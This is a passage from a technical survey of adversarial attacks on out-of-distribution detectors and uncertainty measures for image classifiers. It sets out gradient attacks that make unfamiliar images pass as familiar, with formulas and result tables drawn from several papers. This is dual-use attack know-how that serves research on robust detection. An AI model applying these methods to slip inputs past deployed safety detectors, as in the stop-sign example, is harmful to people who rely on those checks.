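An 8-bit file stores only whole brightness levels, so saving an image rounds its colour values. If a value starts at a whole level, a change smaller than half a level, or about 0.00196, is lost, and a change between half a level and one level becomes a full level. Fort's usual step of 0.0003 is about 0.08 of a level, so six steps in the same direction add up to 0.46 of a level and are lost, while seven add up to 0.54 and become a full level. With the step of 0.0001 that he used for single images, it takes 20 steps in the same direction to change the saved value.

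An attacker can plan for rounding by using a single FGSM step of exactly 1/255. This moves each value by one whole level, unless the value is already at the end of the brightness range or its gradient is zero, and the file stores the result without loss. Rounding makes an attack impossible only if the perturbation limit is below half a level and the image starts with whole levels.

The enlarged images in Fort's experiment differ because interpolation gives them pixel values between whole levels. A value of 100.3 rounds to 100 when saved, but adding 0.3 makes it 100.6, which rounds to 101. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, adding 0.3 raises the saved value by one level about 30% of the time, so the average change is still about 0.3. The remaining rounding errors would act much like small random noise, which the earlier estimate suggests hardly moves this score. Most of the attack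 on the large image would probably survive saving without compression, although Fort didn't test this.

Whether the detector enlarges images itself matters more than rounding. If it accepts 384 × 384 pixel files and passes them to the network unchanged, the attacker controls every value the network receives. If it accepts only 32 × 32 files and enlarges them, the attacker is limited to the much weaker attack.

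Many photographs are larger than the network's input, so the detector has to shrink them. Suppose it averages separate blocks of four pixels. Changing all four pixels by one level changes the average by one level, so the attacker can still make any whole-level change to the network's input, as long as no pixel has to go past its minimum or maximum value. Changing only one of the four by one level changes the average by a quarter of a level, so the attacker can also make changes smaller than half a level at the network's input, even though the file stores only whole levels.

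## Do other out-of-distribution scores fail in the same way?

Other scores fail too, though some need a larger change to the image. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues attacked four undefended scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Even the most resistant score accepted 79% of the altered unfamiliar images at a limit of 2/255 and 96% at 4/255. Tests from 2020 and 2022 gave similar results with other networks and scores.

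### Separate attacks for softmax and distance scores

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images. In their road-scene example, the detector accepts an altered mailbox, which the classifier then calls a stop sign. The detector also rejects an altered stop sign, so the system doesn't act on it.

For scores based on the softmax, their attack takes sign steps that lower one of two quantities:

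$$\ell_{\text{in-to-out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x), \qquad \ell_{\text{out-to-in}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

The first is smallest when all classes have the same probability, so lowering it makes a familiar image look unfamiliar. The second is the predictive entropy, and lowering it makes the classifier confident about an unfamiliar image.

The first objective also avoids the flat region of MSP. In terms of the logits, it equals $\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$ minus the average logit, and its derivative with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$. For a ten-class network that gives its top class a probability of almost 1, the derivative is about 0.9 for the top logit and −0.1 for each of the others. The attack therefore has a clear direction even when the network is very confident about an image.

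The Mahalanobis detector in this test was more elaborate than Fort's. It measured the distance $d_\ell$ to the nearest class mean in several layers of the network and combined the distances with learned weights $\alpha_\ell$:

$$u(x) = b - \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell(x), \qquad p_{\text{in}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(x)}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the estimated probability that the image is familiar. The attack raises $-\log p_{\text{in}}$ for a familiar image and $-\log(1-p_{\text{in}})$ for an unfamiliar one. Their gradients are $-(1-p_{\text{in}})\nabla u$ and $p_{\text{in}}\nabla u$, respectively. Both $1-p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are positive, so apart from rounding, each sign step is the same as a sign step on the weighted sum of distances.

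Both attacks start from a random perturbation and take ten steps. In the main test, the step size and the perturbation limit were both 1/255, so two steps in the same direction bring any colour value to the limit. The other steps are mostly useful for correcting the signs of the perturbation.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' 2020 results with both the familiar and the unfamiliar images attacked. They used a DenseNet, a convolutional network, and averaged the results over six sets of unfamiliar images, including SVHN, textures and photographs of places. One familiar set was GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on a large collection of unrelated images.

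| Familiar data | Detector | FPR95 before | FPR95 under attack | AUROC before | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | MSP | 1.13% | 97.59% | 98.45% | 73.27% |
| GTSRB | ODIN | 1.42% | 75.94% | 98.81% | 75.41% |
| GTSRB | Mahalanobis | 1.31% | 100.00% | 98.29% | 70.45% |
| GTSRB | Outlier exposure | 0.02% | 25.85% | 99.92% | 96.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 51.67% | 99.98% | 91.61% | 10.34% |
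| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 25.76% | 93.45% | 93.92% | 28.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 31.01% | 89.75% | 88.53% | 32.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 4.47% | 99.99% | 98.54% | 25.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 81.72% | 100.00% | 71.89% | 2.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 58.84% | 98.87% | 83.63% | 21.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 53.75% | 95.79% | 70.85% | 17.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 56.49% | 100.00% | 87.73% | 2.94% |

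Under attack, every detector fell well below chance on the two CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure performed best on unaltered images, but its AUROC under attack was lower than that of ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of its scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The two were well separated without an attack. Under attack, the classifier's confidence moved towards 0 for the CIFAR-10 images and towards 1 for the SVHN digits, so the histograms swapped positions.

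ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector may have outperformed MSP partly because of how they were attacked. Both detectors perturb an image slightly before scoring it. The attack on the Mahalanobis detector left this step out, and the attack on ODIN used the ordinary softmax objectives above. An attack computed through the whole detector might have done more damage.

The traffic-sign detectors seem more robust by AUROC, but the Mahalanobis detector accepted every altered unfamiliar image at the 95% threshold. Chen and colleagues also report the detection error, the average of the two error rates at the best possible threshold. For MSP it was 26% on traffic signs, so someone who knew about the attack could have chosen a threshold that prevented much of the damage. On both CIFAR sets it was 50%, which is no better than accepting every image. With a slightly larger perturbation of 3/255, the AUROC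 on traffic signs was only 6.79% for MSP and 8.27% for the Mahalanobis detector.

### Attacking one histogram at a time

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier claims of robustness rested on weak tests. In their main test of ALOE, a detector trained on altered images, Chen and colleagues had limited perturbations to 1/255. Tests of another defence, ATOM, had attacked only unfamiliar images. Tests of a third, OSAD, had attacked the classifier's labels but not the detector's score.

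The new test used PGD to attack the score itself, with a limit of 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues printed several images before and after such an attack, and the pairs look alike.

Their histograms for ALOE and OSAD, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, show large shifts in both directions. Attacking only the familiar images moves the familiar histogram towards the unfamiliar one, and attacking only the unfamiliar images moves the unfamiliar histogram.

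The table gives the AUROC for these detectors and for OpenGAN, a network trained to tell familiar images from outliers and computer-generated fakes. One version of OpenGAN takes another network's features as input, and the other takes pixels. The ALOE row uses MSP as the score, and the OSAD row uses OpenMax, which recalibrates the classifier's output with a probability model for each class.

| Detector (2022, CIFAR-10, 8/255) | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
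|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| OSAD | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenGAN, features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| OpenGAN, pixels | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The effect of an attack on OSAD depends heavily on what the attack targets. An attack on the class labels left the detection AUROC at 81.3%, close to the unattacked figure, while an attack of the same size on the out-of-distribution score lowered it to 54.4%.

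Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all the earlier defences did worse than random. ALOE and OSAD did so only when both sets were attacked, and the researchers write in their appendix that attacking one set is more reasonable in practice. Results are still poor when only one set is attacked. Under the two-normal model, an AUROC of 53.8% means the detector accepts about 93% of the altered unfamiliar images.

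Azizmalayeri and colleagues also changed the defences in their re-test. They trained them for a limit of 8/255 and list Food-101, a set of food photographs, as their outlier training set, whereas Chen and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images. These changes may have weakened ALOE. With both sets attacked at 4/255, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.5% for their ALOE network, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 37.3%. The test images differed too, so we can't tell from the gap which change mattered most. At 4/255, the original network still accepted 82.5% of the unfamiliar images.

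Near images were easier to disguise than far ones for two of the scores, contrary to Fort's weak evidence that far images are easier. After an attack on the unfamiliar images only, the feature version of OpenGAN had an AUROC of 48.6% against handwritten digits, a far set, and 29.6% against CIFAR-100, a near one. The Relative Mahalanobis distance on a Vision Transformer had AUROCs of 55.0% and 36.4% against the same sets. The choice of far set may matter more than distance itself.

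### Four undefended scores in 2026

Stoica and colleagues attacked MSP, energy, GEN and fDBD on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. GEN replaces the entropy of the class probabilities with a generalised form that separates familiar from unfamiliar images more sharply. fDBD estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, because the features of unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to those boundaries.

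This table covers the out-to-in attack (PGD-max in the paper) with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Each attack used 40 PGD steps. Each cell gives the FPR95 and then the AUROC, averaged over three trained networks and six unfamiliar sets (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and places).

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.59% / 57.81% | 99.27% / 25.06% | 99.99% / 3.76% |
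| Energy | 93.80% / 55.20% | 99.34% / 22.85% | 99.99% / 3.24% |
| GEN | 93.09% / 56.93% | 99.31% / 24.07% | 99.99% / 3.51% |
| fDBD | 78.99% / 69.51% | 96.00% / 43.52% | 99.64% / 17.86% |

MSP, energy and GEN are within three points of each other at every limit, so the choice among them makes almost no difference here, although researchers have good reasons to prefer one to another on unaltered images. fDBD is clearly harder to fool at 2/255. At 4/255 its AUROC is still about 18 points higher than MSP's, but at the usual threshold it rejects only 4 altered images in 100, compared with about 1 for MSP.

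These AUROCs can't be compared directly with those from 2020. If both histograms shift equally, attacking both sets at 1/255 should move the histograms toward each other about as far as attacking one set at 2/255. Yet MSP's AUROC was 10.34% in the first case and 57.81% in the second. The networks, the unfamiliar images and the attack objectives all differed, and no one has tested which of these differences explains the gap.

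### Is one direction easier?

The next table gives the AUROC for both directions and both sets of familiar data.

| Score | Limit | CIFAR-10, out-to-in | CIFAR-10, in-to-out | CIFAR-100, out-to-in | CIFAR-100, in-to-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2/255 | 57.81% | 68.44% | 43.06% | 49.66% |
| Energy | 2/255 | 55.20% | 72.34% | 47.35% | 48.83% |
| GEN | 2/255 | 56.93% | 72.01% | 47.02% | 49.92% |
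| fDBD | 2/255 | 69.51% | 76.23% | 51.21% | 54.74% |
| MSP | 8/255 | 3.76% | 27.89% | 5.73% | 18.46% |
| Energy | 8/255 | 3.24% | 20.79% | 5.23% | 2.11% |
| GEN | 8/255 | 3.51% | 26.04% | 5.87% | 3.69% |
| fDBD | 8/255 | 17.86% | 35.54% | 11.02% | 11.03% |

With CIFAR-10, disguising unfamiliar images did more damage than disguising familiar ones for every score and limit, possibly because training moves familiar images away from the class boundaries. Unfamiliar images often lie near several boundaries, where a small change can make the network favor one class. A 100-class network is usually less confident about familiar images, which would explain why the two attacks did more similar amounts of damage with CIFAR-100. At 8/255, disguising familiar images did slightly more damage to energy and GEN on that dataset.

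MSP seems to withstand the in-to-out attack on CIFAR-100 better than energy does (18.46% against 2.11%). This may be an artefact of the attack, because Stoica and colleagues took the gradient of each score directly, and MSP's gradient almost vanishes on familiar images that the model classifies confidently. Chen and colleagues used a logit-friendly objective and brought MSP down to 2.39% on CIFAR-100 with a perturbation of only 1/255, although they attacked both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets.

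The FPR95 for an in-to-out attack uses a threshold recomputed from the attacked familiar images, so it can rise even though the unfamiliar images haven't changed. For MSP on CIFAR-10, it rises from 74.24% at 2/255 to 99.53% at 8/255. The paper doesn't report how many of the attacked images the original threshold would reject.

Stoica and colleagues suggest that detectors are more vulnerable on CIFAR-100 because 100 classes have more complex boundaries. The results at 2/255 fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the histograms overlap more before any attack. In the 2020 test, MSP had an AUROC of 91.61% on unaltered images with CIFAR-10 and 71.89% with CIFAR-100. The 2026 paper gives no unattacked results for the four scores, so the size of each drop is unknown. At 8/255, the out-to-in attack left MSP, energy and GEN with slightly higher AUROCs on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10,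 which doesn't fit either explanation.

### Why do scores from features and outputs share the weakness?

Post-hoc scores apply different formulas to the same network. Suppose a score depends on the features $z$, and let $v$ be its gradient with respect to those features. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x s = J_z^{\top} v$$

where $J_z$ is again the matrix of the features' derivatives. The logits are also computed from the features, so this covers MSP, energy and GEN as well as fDBD and a Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. Choosing another score changes $v$ but leaves $J_z$ as it was.

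Take a network with two features and three pixels, in which $z_1$ has the pixel gradient (2, −1, 1) and $z_2$ has (1, 3, −1).

| Score | Gradient | Shift at a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | (2, −1, 1) | 0.04 |
| $z_2$ | (1, 3, −1) | 0.05 |
| $z_1+z_2$ | (3, 2, 0) | 0.05 |
| $z_1-z_2$ | (1, −4, 2) | 0.07 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so a weighted sum of the two features has a zero gradient only if both weights are zero. ResNet-18 has 512 features and a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, which is more than enough that the features can respond to the pixels in different ways. If they do, any score that reacts to a small change in the features also reacts to some small change in the pixels.

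Scores can still differ in how far they move. The attack's success depends on the size of the shift compared with the width of the histograms, and a formula would be harder to attack if it relied on features that changes to the pixels barely affect. But the network would have to learn such features, and ordinary training for accuracy does little to produce them.

fDBD is also closer to the output-based scores than its description suggests. If the last layer computes $f_i = w_i^{\top}z + b_i$, the distance from the features to the boundary between the top class $m$ and another class $j$ is

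$$\frac{f_m - f_j}{\|w_m - w_j\|_2}$$

Each distance is a gap between two logits, divided by a constant. An attack that raises the top logit and lowers the others increases all of these distances and also lowers MSP and the entropy. Combining several such scores would probably add little protection, because one perturbation could work against all of them.

The pixel version of OpenGAN has its own network and did worst in the 2022 table, so a shared classifier can't be the whole explanation. OpenGAN's score is still a differentiable function of the pixels, so PGD can follow its gradient too.

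### How much does one step achieve?

Chen and colleagues used attacks with ten steps and Stoica and colleagues used 40, so their results don't show what a single FGSM step would do to these undefended scores. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares one step with 20 on a related task, where a defended detector looks for anomalies after seeing only a few normal examples. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the table gives the AUROC for whole images.

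| Dataset | No attack | One FGSM step | PGD, 20 steps | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 73.3% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

On MVTec-AD, the single step caused a 19.5-point drop, about 91% of the 21.5-point drop caused by 20 steps. The share was 87% on MPDD and 58% on VisA. Testing with FGSM alone would have given nearly the right answer on MVTec-AD and MPDD but greatly underestimated the damage on VisA.

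The adaptive attack, built for this detector, averages the gradient over ten shifted copies of the image at every step. On MVTec-AD, it lowered the AUROC by another 9 points, while going from one step to 20 had lowered it by only 2, so fitting the attack to the detector mattered more there than adding steps. On VisA, the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than plain PGD.

These shares may not apply to an undefended score, because defences often make a score change more smoothly with the pixels, which helps a single-step attack.

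Azizmalayeri and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 100 on three defended detectors. They set the step size to 2.5 times the limit divided by the number of steps. In the one-step attack, the step is therefore larger than the whole permitted range, so projection leaves every colour value at the limit, as FGSM does, except that the gradient comes from a random starting point. Ten steps were enough against two of the detectors, but the attack needed 50 against the third, their own ATD, so a ten-step test would have made ATD look more robust than it was.

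## Can entropy and Bayesian uncertainty be pushed down as well?

Gradient attacks can also push down entropy and Bayesian uncertainty, although the attacker has to fool many networks at once. Most of the scores discussed so far come from a single trained network, whereas Bayesian models, ensembles and dropout sampling combine the predictions of several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. In tests published between 2020 and 2025, gradient attacks lowered the uncertainty of all these methods, in some cases almost to zero.

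### Why might disagreement protect a detector?

Training a classifier produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, and averages the predictions of $S$ networks drawn from it:

$$\bar p_i(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_i(x,\theta_s)$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the $s$-th set of weights. The exact posterior of a neural network is usually too hard to compute, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it, often a normal one. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network on every pass, so each pass uses a slightly different network.

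All these networks learned from the same familiar images, so they tend to agree on similar ones. Nothing in their training makes them agree on an unfamiliar image. The entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction includes this disagreement:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p(x,\theta_s))}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I(x)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks. It stands for noise in the data, such as a sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The second part, the mutual information, stands for lack of knowledge. The literature calls them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. With two networks and two classes, they work like this:

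| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

To push total uncertainty close to zero, an attacker must make all the networks confident in the same class. If five networks give a class an average probability of 0.99, each of them must give it at least 0.95. This requirement might make an ensemble seem hard to fool.

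### The gradient is an average too

An average of differentiable functions is differentiable, so the attacker can still compute a gradient:

$$\nabla_x H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i \log \bar p_i(x)\,\nabla_x p_i(x,\theta_s)$$

The attacker backpropagates through each network, averages the gradients and steps in the direction of the average's sign. Partial cancellation between the gradients weakens the attack, as with Fort's pair of averaged Mahalanobis detectors, but only complete cancellation would stop it.

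In a variational or dropout model, the detector will draw different networks from the ones the attacker used. The attacker therefore draws new networks at every step, looking for a perturbation that works on most of them.

The entropy has an awkward flat point. If the averaged prediction is exactly uniform, $\log \bar p_i$ is the same for every class and the gradient is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. An attacker can avoid this by picking a class $c$ and lowering $-\log \bar p_c(x)$, whose gradient is

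$$-\frac{\sum_s \nabla_x p_c(x,\theta_s)}{\sum_s p_c(x,\theta_s)}$$

The denominator is positive and the same for every pixel, so the sign step depends only on the numerator. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) use the class with the highest average probability as $c$ and call this the stabilizing attack. They also tried lowering the variance of the networks' predictions directly.

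### A Bayesian network that mistakes letters for digits

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a variational network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used notMNIST, which has the letters A to J in many fonts, for unfamiliar images. On unaltered images, predictive entropy was low for digits and higher for letters.

One of their attacks moves the averaged probabilities towards a target $G$ by reducing $\|\bar p - G\|_2^2$. To raise a digit's entropy, the attack sets $G$ to a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes. The gradient is a product of two averages, which the attack estimates from separate samples of networks because using the same sample for both would bias the estimate of the product.

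Their other attack moves the whole predictive distribution towards a target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. To lower a letter's entropy, the target gives one class all the probability, and the divergence becomes the $-\log \bar p_c$ above. Both attacks follow the gradient itself rather than its sign, under an L2 limit.

When the change to each image was limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, lowering the letters' entropy almost removed the difference between letters and digits. Raising the digits' entropy was easier and left the network nearly useless as a detector. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a change of that size spread evenly alters each pixel by about 0.018, or 4.6 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack can also concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

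To measure how this affects rejection, Arce and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, discarded the images with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. With a perfect detector, discarding half would leave only digits. If entropy carried no information, about half of the remaining images would be letters, and since every answer for a letter is wrong, accuracy would be at most about 50%. The attack sharply reduced accuracy whatever share of the images they kept. They report these results only as curves and density plots, without numerical values.

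The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so this experiment alone provides little evidence about larger Bayesian models. The attacker also had white-box access. In a separate test on wine data, Arce and colleagues found that attacks on the predictive distribution worked almost as well when the attacker had the wrong network architecture. In a simple linear model, however, an attacker with different training data and a different prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) couldn't raise the uncertainty at all.

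### An entropy attack on an adversarially trained model

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set, usually ones altered to change the predicted label. It might also make entropy harder to raise. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that entropy increases near the boundary between two classes, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an image across that boundary. This argument covers only in-to-out attacks, because an out-to-in attack moves an image away from the boundary, which training against label changes isn't designed to prevent.

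In October 2025, Arce and colleagues tested the idea in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* by attacking MNIST digits to raise their entropy. The attack had an L2 limit of 2, or about 18 brightness levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The loss in the table is the average $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class, so lower is better.

| Bayesian network | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Loss before | Loss under attack |
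|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarially trained | 87% | 79% | 2.82 | 3.24 |

The adversarially trained model was already 9 points less accurate before the entropy attack, and the gap grew by only one point under it, so most of the model's poor result comes from its training. The paper suggests instead that the attack exploits weaknesses in the model's probabilities.

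Accuracy is also an indirect measure here, because the prediction for a digit can become very uncertain and still be correct. The table doesn't show how many digits a detector would reject.

### Gaussian processes, dropout and ensembles, 2022–2023

Larger networks had already failed under out-to-in attacks in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested the attacks on deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP. DUQ measures how close an image's features are to a learned centre for each class. DUE and SNGP top a network with a Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data.

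The attack raised the probability of the class that the model already predicted. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method rejected for having a top probability below 0.9. The familiar data were MNIST and CIFAR-10. The L-infinity limit was 0.1 for notMNIST and 0.016 (about 4/255) for SVHN.

| Method (2022) | notMNIST before | notMNIST attacked | SVHN before | SVHN attacked |
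|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% or 39% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

The paper prints two values for the ensemble on attacked SVHN images. SNGP's average entropy on those images fell from 1.04 to 0.04.

The ensemble's smaller loss is weak evidence that ensembles resist attack, because Zeng and colleagues attacked it with a single step and the other methods with ten. When they raised the perturbation limit on SVHN to 0.031 and then 0.063, the ensemble rejected more images, 59% and then 76%. A good attack can't get worse as the limit grows, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed, but a single large step can overshoot, as in the earlier squared-distance example.

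DUE's rejection rate on SVHN stayed between 80% and 82% at the larger limits, which could mean that the method resists the attack or that the attack stalled. DUQ had no such floor and rejected only 4% at a limit of 0.063.

The threshold of 0.9 also makes the methods hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues didn't set it from familiar images or report how many of those each method would reject, so a model that is unsure about everything would do well on this test. This matters for their adversarially trained ensemble, which still rejected 90% of the attacked SVHN images at 0.016, down from 98%.

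In 2023, Ledda and colleagues gave ensembles a harder test, using PGD with 150 steps and perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacks lowered both the entropy and the variance. At 8/255, they reduced the variance on test images to about $10^{-6}$ for a five-network ensemble and about $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout.

They were surprised to find ensembles the least robust. One possible reason is that the attacker knows all five networks exactly, while dropout draws new networks after the attack has finished. They suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust. Both variances are very small, though, so the difference may not matter once a detector applies a threshold.

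For out-distribution data, they mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 attacked CIFAR-100 images and rejected the most uncertain ones first. As the limit grew, the models began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, saying that the unfamiliar images ended up more uncertain.)

DUQ seemed to hold up better at the larger limits in this test, and Ledda and colleagues suggest that such methods may give unfamiliar images higher uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that, if they used the same settings throughout, the attack on DUQ never came close to the limit of 8/255. It took ten steps of 0.001, which can change a colour value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

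### Dirichlet models

Dirichlet models use a single network instead of many. For each image, the network outputs a positive number $\alpha_i$ for every class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. The average probability of class $i$ is $\alpha_i/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_i$ and roughly measures the amount of evidence. With two classes, $\alpha$ values of (100, 100) and (1, 1) both give average probabilities of 50%, but (100, 100) indicates strong evidence that the classes are equally likely, while (1, 1) indicates hardly any evidence.

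*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) attacked the differential entropy of this distribution, which is high when the distribution is spread out. The paper used PGD in both directions under an L2 limit. The table covers the out-to-in attack, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data.

| Model (2020) | No attack | L2 limit 0.2 | L2 limit 0.5 | L2 limit 1.0 |
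|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8% | 40.7% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| PriorNet | 54.4% | 30.7% | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| DDNet | 82.8% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| EvNet | 80.3% | 46.5% | 34.6% | 28.0% |

An L2 perturbation of 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR-sized image changes each pixel by about 0.9 brightness levels, and one of 0.5 changes each pixel by about 2.3 levels.

These figures are areas under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), for which chance is the share of positive images in the test rather than 50%. The paper describes the unfamiliar images as positive, but the numbers fit only if the familiar ones are. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as positives and the 26,032 SVHN test images as negatives, chance is about 28%. A completely reversed ranking gives 15.4%, matching the lowest value in the paper's results. Three of the four models were therefore below chance at a limit of 0.5,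 and DDNet ranked almost every image the wrong way round at 1.0.

Attacking the familiar images had a similar effect, with values between 17.9% and 28.9% at a limit of 0.5. In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues again conclude that these models' uncertainty estimates are not robust.

### Does lack of knowledge resist better than noise?

A linear model in the 2025 work by Arce and colleagues gives the clearest case, and there lack of knowledge is the only part an attacker can move. For an input $x$, the variance of the prediction is

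$$x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x + \sigma^2$$

The first term represents lack of knowledge, and the matrix $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. The second represents noise, which is the same for every input, so its gradient is zero. The first term has the form of a Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, so an out-to-in attacker lowers it by moving the input towards that centre.

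Arce and colleagues tried the opposite attack, which was to make the variance four times as large. With two independent inputs of variance 1 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the first term of the variance is roughly $\|x\|_2^2/(n+1)$ for $n$ training examples. To reach the target, the attacker would have to move the input to about 46 units from the centre with 700 examples, or about 5.7 units with ten. The input they show starts 0.54 units from the centre, so even with ten examples, a perturbation of 2 can raise the variance only from about 1.03 to 1.6. This agrees with their finding that the attack fell short of its target in that case.

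More data didn't always stop the attack from working. When the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, the attack raised the variance even with 1,000 data points. Such data contain little information about what happens when the two inputs differ, so the model remains uncertain about those cases.

In an image classifier, the part of the uncertainty due to noise also depends on the pixels, so an attacker can change it as well as the part due to lack of knowledge. Ledda and colleagues measure lack of knowledge by variance and noise by entropy, and the stabilizing attack lowered both. Attacking the variance directly was less effective against entropy.

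Using disagreement alone as the score doesn't protect a detector from these attacks. Total entropy is the sum of disagreement and another non-negative part, so an attack that brings total entropy close to zero also brings disagreement close to zero. An attacker can also remove disagreement without lowering total entropy. In the two-network example, moving the predictions from (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5) for both networks leaves total entropy at 0.693 but removes all the disagreement. The detector then accepts the image as familiar even though both networks are completely unsure of its class.

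## Does an attack on the class label also move the score?

An attack on the class label usually moves the OOD score too. A weak attack tends to make a familiar image look less familiar, but a strong one can make it look more familiar than it did before the attack.

Papers use "adversarial robustness" for two tests. In one, the tester alters a familiar image until the classifier mislabels it, then checks whether the detector rejects it. In the other, the tester attacks the detector's score. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* and run the first on 16 detectors. The attacker in that test knows the classifier's weights and ignores the detector.

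Rejecting an attacked image is useful because the classifier now gets it wrong, but the image's content is still in-distribution, so it isn't obvious that a detector should reject it. Lorenz and colleagues therefore also compare which parts of the image influence the label before and after the attack. These parts often change, though the DeepFool attack left them almost the same in many images.

### Why the score can rise and then fall

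The usual label attack raises the loss $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Writing out the softmax shows that the energy score is part of this loss:

$$J(x,y) = -f_y(x) + \log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)} = -f_y(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

$$\nabla J = -\nabla f_y - \nabla s_{\text{energy}}$$

The attacker can raise the loss by lowering the correct logit or by lowering the energy score. While the classifier is confident and correct, the energy score is close to $-f_y$, so lowering the correct logit raises the energy score and makes the image look less familiar. Once the logit of a wrong class $c$ is much larger than the others, the energy score is close to $-f_c$ and the loss is close to $f_c - f_y$. Raising the loss further pushes up the wrong logit, which lowers the energy score.

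For example, a classifier might have one feature $z$ and two classes, with logits $f_y = 3 - z$ for the correct class and $f_c = 3 + z$ for the wrong class. The correct class has its mean at $z=-3$, the wrong class has its mean at $z=3$, and both have a variance of 1. The attack starts at the correct class's mean and increases $z$.

| Feature $z$ | Label loss | MSP score | Entropy | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
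|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | −0.998 | 0.02 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0.69 | −3.7 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | −0.998 | 0.02 | −6.0 | 0 |
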